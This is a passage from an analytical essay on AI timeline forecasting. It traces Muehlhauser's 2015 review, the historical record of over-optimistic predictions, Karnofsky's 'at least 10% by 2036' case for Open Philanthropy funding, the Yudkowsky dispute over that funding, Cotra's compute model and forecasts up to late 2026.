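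Muehlhauser's loss-of-control variant is much closer to being met, because it leaves out physical work. Two of its occupations, AI research and computer security, are largely software work, where models are strong. But it requires the skill of a 90th-percentile worker after a month of training. Matching ordinary experts on prepared tasks falls short of that, since a leading researcher also chooses the problems and keeps a project going for months. The variant is probably still unmet, but this is much less certain than for HLMI. A funder reassured by the ten-year prediction in 2015 would have learned little about the milestone most relevant to the risks it was worried about.

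### The video-game example

Muehlhauser's other example was a person who measures progress toward HLMI by how well AI plays video games. In 2015 the most general AI system could not beat all the games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. This person might guess that AI would need at least 15 years to beat humans at every PlayStation 3 game, and might ask not to hear more until a system had beaten *Grand Theft Auto V* using only the pixels on the screen.

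Something very similar took 11 years. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents an agent that finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a newer game also set in a large open city, in 23.7 hours. An average player takes about 27.3 hours (Faisal, *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, 2026). The agent saw only the screen and used a keyboard and mouse. It also finished an expansion of the game that was not in its training data. The original Lumine had needed extra training for particular games (*GameWorld*, 2026).

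AI is still some way from the harder target of playing every game on a console. Zou reports that Lumine 2 finished the main stories of *Cyberpunk 2077* and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2*. It also made hours of progress in more than 30 other games, without necessarily finishing them. The imagined 15-year period ends in 2030.

Zou found that the agent's remaining failures came mainly from memory and from learning new things while playing. Muehlhauser had included long-term memory in his sample list of missing abilities in 2015, so he had identified a real and lasting weakness. Yet Lumine 2 finished a 24-hour game with only a detailed memory of 24 seconds and a rougher one of several minutes. Forecasters who list the abilities a task seems to need therefore can't be sure that a machine needs all of them, and their "shortest path" may not be the shortest.

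### The jump in investment

Muehlhauser's 2013 post listed events that could upset any long forecast. By 2015 he thought one of them, "a tipping point in development incentives", might already have been under way when he wrote the post. He relied on Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who argued that several applications had become good enough to sell, so even small improvements were worth large sums and attracted more research money. Russell estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

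The jump in investment affects both of the methods above. Researchers made their slow early progress with little money, so that pace is a poor guide to what a rich industry can do. More money also brings forward the dates forecast from hardware trends, even if prices fall no faster. Grace expected somebody to build a human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, while Moravec set the threshold at $1,000. This difference alone made her date more than a decade earlier than his. Muehlhauser gave the jump in investment only a paragraph, which in hindsight was too little, and did not change any figure because of it.

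### Were past forecasts always too early?

Sceptics often argue that AI researchers have promised human-level machines for decades and have always been wrong, so one should push any current forecast later. Muehlhauser tested this in May 2016 by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions. He set out the evidence on a companion page, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

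In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser found that hype about HLMI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be doing the hardest scientific work by 1978. Some famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the quotation was made up, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

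Muehlhauser was too generous to Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubted that Simon meant HLMI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, if the machines' lead is smaller there than elsewhere. Simon's claim about what machines could do still sounds like HLMI.

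The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems" rather than HLMI. Companies were buying these programs to imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser used contains only three forecasts of HLMI from 1971 to 1992, all based on hardware extrapolation. Even during the boom, senior researchers were wary of inflated expectations. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn colleagues that such expectations could end in disaster.

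Researchers had already grown cautious by 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists answered a poll that Donald Michie reported the following year. As Muehlhauser gives the results, 27% expected adult human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Kaj Sotala's behalf, has the raw counts:

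| Answer | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this is longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who would have said 35 may have chosen 50. Michie's paper also contains little about how the poll was run (AI Impacts 2015). The poll is still better evidence of what researchers thought than a few famous quotations. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll's 63 answers with only six early public statements, which were more optimistic.

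Muehlhauser also found that the collection of individual predictions was not very diverse. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The printed counts are 5, 18 and 23 for these groups and 29 for everyone else, which add up to 75. The last figure should apparently be 19, which would bring the total to 65 and the three groups' share to 71%. With so few sources, an apparent trend may only reflect who was making predictions in each decade. This also weakens Muehlhauser's observation, based on a chart that included this collection, that the median forecast had moved later by about a year per year.

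The historical case for pushing forecasts later therefore rests mainly on one period and a few prominent optimists, whom many contemporaries did not believe. At a 1961 panel Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser guessed that, at the time, he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with sceptics such as Pierce after more than 40. He admitted he couldn't be sure, since he already knew what had happened.

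The sceptics' argument is also flawed because, until HLMI exists, a forecast of it can be proved wrong only by being too early. The 37 people in Michie's poll who chose 50 years or less were all wrong, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2100 is too late. We would see only early misses so far even if forecasters erred equally in both directions, as Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts in general. The early record is a good reason to discount confident short dates from well-known enthusiasts, but little reason to add decades to a survey's median.

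## From a wide estimate to a funding decision

None of this evidence narrows the date much. Muehlhauser concluded that we know "very little" about when HLMI will arrive, and that both experts and laypeople should give only very wide ranges. His own 70% confidence interval was "something like" 10 to 120 years from then, or about 2025 to 2135.

He called this estimate "unstable and uncertain". By "unstable" he meant that if he forgot his answer and somebody asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years instead. By "uncertain" he probably meant that he had little evidence for the numbers. For example, two people can both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one after tossing it a thousand times and the other without having seen it. The second person's estimate is more uncertain, because a few tosses could change it a lot.

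### What the interval implies

If Muehlhauser meant his 70% interval to leave a 15% chance at each end, he gave HLMI a 15% chance of arriving before October 2025. That seems high given his confident prediction that it would not arrive within ten years. His other answer, 15 to 90 years, fits the prediction better because it gives HLMI a 15% chance of arriving before 2030. He may also have rounded the numbers, or not meant to split the remaining 30% equally.

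The review gives no median, and the interval doesn't determine one. The midpoint between 10 and 120 years is 65 years, or 2080. If we instead think in ratios, as people often do about long waits, half the middle value seems as likely as double, and the middle is the square root of 10 × 120, about 35 years, or 2050. The TOP100 median is also 2050, so Muehlhauser may have just put wide margins around the survey's answer.

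For a funder, the chance of early arrival matters more than the median. Any central interval starting at 10 years puts 15% of the probability before 2025, so the chance of HLMI by 2035 is at least 15%. If the distribution is a bell curve on the ratio scale, that chance is about a third.

### Why experts disagree

Muehlhauser complained that almost no forecaster explained their predicted date in enough detail for critics to find the number they disputed. Forecasters used surveys and hardware trends, but also gut feelings that they had never put into words and perhaps couldn't.

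In conversation, Muehlhauser could sometimes find an apparent reason for a disagreement about timelines. One person might expect HLMI late because past forecasts had failed. Another might extrapolate from decades of slow progress without accounting for how little money the field had then. But when he seemed to change someone's mind on such a point, their overall forecast rarely changed. He suspected that the stated reasons had never determined the forecast, and that this might be true of his own forecasts too.

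A more charitable explanation is that someone with ten weak reasons for a date should barely change it when one of them fails. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to refute several of the reasons and see whether the date changes. Muehlhauser's own interval did not change in the 2016 revisions, but it was so wide that almost no new argument would have required changing it.

### A lower bar than HLMI

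In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, drew on the review to help explain why the organisation planned to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, forecast "transformative AI" instead of HLMI. He defined it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also described three kinds of AI that would probably meet this definition:

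- systems that can do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change;
- systems that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016;
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a change.

Transformative AI is a lower bar than HLMI because a system can be transformative even if it is good at only a few things. An AI that greatly sped up science would count even if it couldn't mend a roof. Karnofsky thought that HLMI, on Müller and Bostrom's one-line definition, would probably count as transformative. This is less clear with Muehlhauser's tighter definition, because a machine that costs 10,000 times as much as a worker would fail the second description of transformative AI, though it could still meet the first, which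 sets no limit on cost.

A definition based on effects is also harder to check, because people may not agree on what drove an economic revolution until long after the technology has arrived.

### From the survey to "at least 10%"

Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

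The review supported this claim in four steps:

1. TOP100 was the most useful survey available.
2. Its 10% dates for HLMI had a median of 2024 and a mean of 2034, both before 2036.
3. Transformative AI is mostly a lower bar than HLMI, so it should arrive no later.
4. The survey therefore pointed to at least a 10% chance by 2036.

The median is 12 years before the cutoff, but the mean is only two years before it, with a standard error of about six years. Karnofsky argued from the survey, although Muehlhauser's own interval would have supported a higher probability, at least 15% by 2035 for the harder target.

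He had strong reservations about the survey, many of which he shared with Muehlhauser. He mainly objected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without building a model or breaking the question into parts. He also feared that they had extrapolated past progress and ignored how fast the field was growing, which would have made their dates too late. For example, Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion.

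Other errors could make the survey estimates too early or too late. Researchers might underestimate the obstacles in fields they didn't know, or overlook a method from another field that would solve their own hardest problem. If a few people were working on a method general enough to produce transformative AI, a survey average would give their answers no extra weight. Karnofsky thought these problems "seriously undermine" any reliance on the surveys. He also gave hardware trends little weight, though he noted that affordable computers might already match the brain.

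He used Muehlhauser's page on past forecasts to answer the objection that AI researchers had raised too many false alarms. He accepted that they had been too optimistic in at least one early period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. But he saw little sign of similar overconfidence since the 1970s, so he discounted researchers' views only somewhat.

He also considered the objection that such an extreme prediction needs extremely strong evidence. He partly agreed, but replied that two comparable changes had happened within the past 10,000 years, and that the survey's 90% dates fell well within the next 200 years. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because Müller and Bostrom's averages left out everyone who answered "never".

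### The conversations that counted for more

Karnofsky put much more weight on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They discussed whether AI would need a very large number of specialised insights or only a few broad ones. Recent progress gave some support to the second view, since a single approach, deep learning, had improved results in several areas. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough for transformative AI.

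The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that humans can do and AI could not. Karnofsky concluded that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might share solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. By contrast, growing meat from stem cells involved several steps that experiments and regulators would obviously delay. Together, the researchers' own estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

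Muehlhauser used a list of missing abilities to argue that HLMI was at least ten years away, and Karnofsky used the same kind of list to argue that nobody could rule out transformative AI within 20 years. Both arguments depended on intuition about how hard the missing abilities were to achieve. Karnofsky's advisers had at least thought about the question at length, and he doubted that the survey respondents had.

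However, the advisers were close friends of Karnofsky's, early in their careers and, as he acknowledged, not a representative sample. Muehlhauser had rejected surveys because their respondents weren't chosen by an objective rule. The list of advisers was unpublished, so outsiders could not check it, and Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince them.

He gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. This partly answers the charge that 10% was just the number he gave to anything he couldn't rule out.

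The review therefore served mainly as a check on a view Karnofsky had formed in other ways. He wrote that he would have thought "quite differently" if the surveys' 10% dates had been much later, or if computers had clearly been decades from matching the brain. It is hard to know how strict this check was, because someone who distrusted the respondents as much as he did could also have found reasons to dismiss a late date.

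Even without the 10% figure, Karnofsky wrote, AI risk would probably have remained a focus area, but with a lower priority. The review probably influenced spending, but only slightly.

### Did long timelines steer the money?

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had been badly wrong about timelines and had let that error determine its funding decisions. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an Open Philanthropy employee, that put the median date about 30 years away. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

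Yudkowsky said in advance that statements such as "10% by 2036" would not count in Open Philanthropy's favour. He compared them to a well-dressed expert telling passengers on a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week, just as they are starting to listen to the person shouting about lifeboats.

He posted the same text, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, on the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky replied. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent a lot of time on what to do if transformative AI was ten, five or three years away. A 10–50% chance of it by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action". He thought that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more technical safety research and less policy work, and that following their advice would often have made things worse. He accepted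 that his forecast might count as bad, since he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%.

Other replies on LessWrong were mixed. A researcher whose former centre had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that a 30-year median roughly described the organisation's view around 2020. He doubted that it had much effect on technical grants, because funders tend to plan for scenarios in which AI arrives early, where they can do the most good. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 with two people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without persuading them of the risk. If this is accurate, the public record understates how seriously some of the organisation's advisers took early dates.

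Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford" of having long timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord replied on another forum with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight participants gave median dates for AGI between 2024 and 2079, and the middle of these was 2034. This is good evidence against the charge about Oxford, but we can infer little from it about the funder.

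The 2015 and 2016 texts don't fit the charge well. Muehlhauser gave no median, and Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum. Karnofsky wrote that he needed this view of the next 20 years to justify giving AI such a high priority, so the possibility of early arrival was a stated reason for funding the work. But both texts are compatible with a median of 2050 or later, and an applicant can't tell from a minimum of 10% whether the funder believes 12% or 50%. The texts also don't show how staff chose particular grants or what staff believed by 2020.

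Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the argument that Open Philanthropy had planned for AI to arrive early. He replied that when a funder thinks AI is probably far off and pays for papers "just in case", the papers tend to do more harm than good. This claim concerns the quality of the grants, and it could be true no matter when the funder expected AI to arrive.

### From a gut estimate to explicit models

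Open Philanthropy later published much more detailed work on timelines. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists the main reports and says the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI.

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when someone could afford it. Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quoted her main assumptions. Her six estimates of the computation needed with 2020 methods ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, by analogy with what a person learns in a lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, by analogy with all of evolution. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, and that cheaper computing and bigger budgets would let developers buy more computation. Her median date was about 2050.

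This method allows for better algorithms and growing investment, which addresses two of the objections to the hardware extrapolations in Muehlhauser's review. But it still relies heavily on comparisons with biology, and its highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion.

The report also gave critics specific numbers to dispute, as Muehlhauser had wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI much sooner, changed each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own beliefs and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people start with an intuition and then look for settings to match it, much as Muehlhauser had suspected in 2015. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, he and Cotra could see which settings accounted for the difference between their dates.

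In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy set aside technical questions about AI and instead used the history of other technologies to estimate how long AI might take. The formerly funded researcher recalled that Davidson's dates were much later than Cotra's. Davidson's 2023 report, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, pointed to earlier dates. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on the report said its basic model had existed since December 2021. Before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy was therefore already paying for work that pointed to shorter timelines, though it had not yet published that work.

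Karnofsky combined several of these approaches on his blog, Cold Takes. *Where AI forecasting stands today* gives transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 had hardly changed after five years and several long reports. The main addition was a median, which neither he (in 2016) nor Muehlhauser (in 2015) had given.

### Forecasts in late 2026

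Some of the earliest dates now come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could use only one or the other. They changed their forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

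This milestone resembles Muehlhauser's loss-of-control variant much more than HLMI, because it involves no physical work. Forecasts of economic change give later dates. In the replies to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett put his median for transformative AI at about 2045, using Cotra's strict definition, which requires AI to be able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Both forecasts could be right if companies automate AI research long before the wider economy changes.

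Individual forecasts are still unstable. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 by April 2025, and then to 2030 by that November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that the following spring his median for fully automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. As of 2015, Muehlhauser had rarely seen a forecast date move like this when a premise changed.

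Recent short-term forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

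Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd's results are therefore a better reason to bring forward dates for automated research than dates for transformative AI, which depend on how quickly new abilities change the economy.
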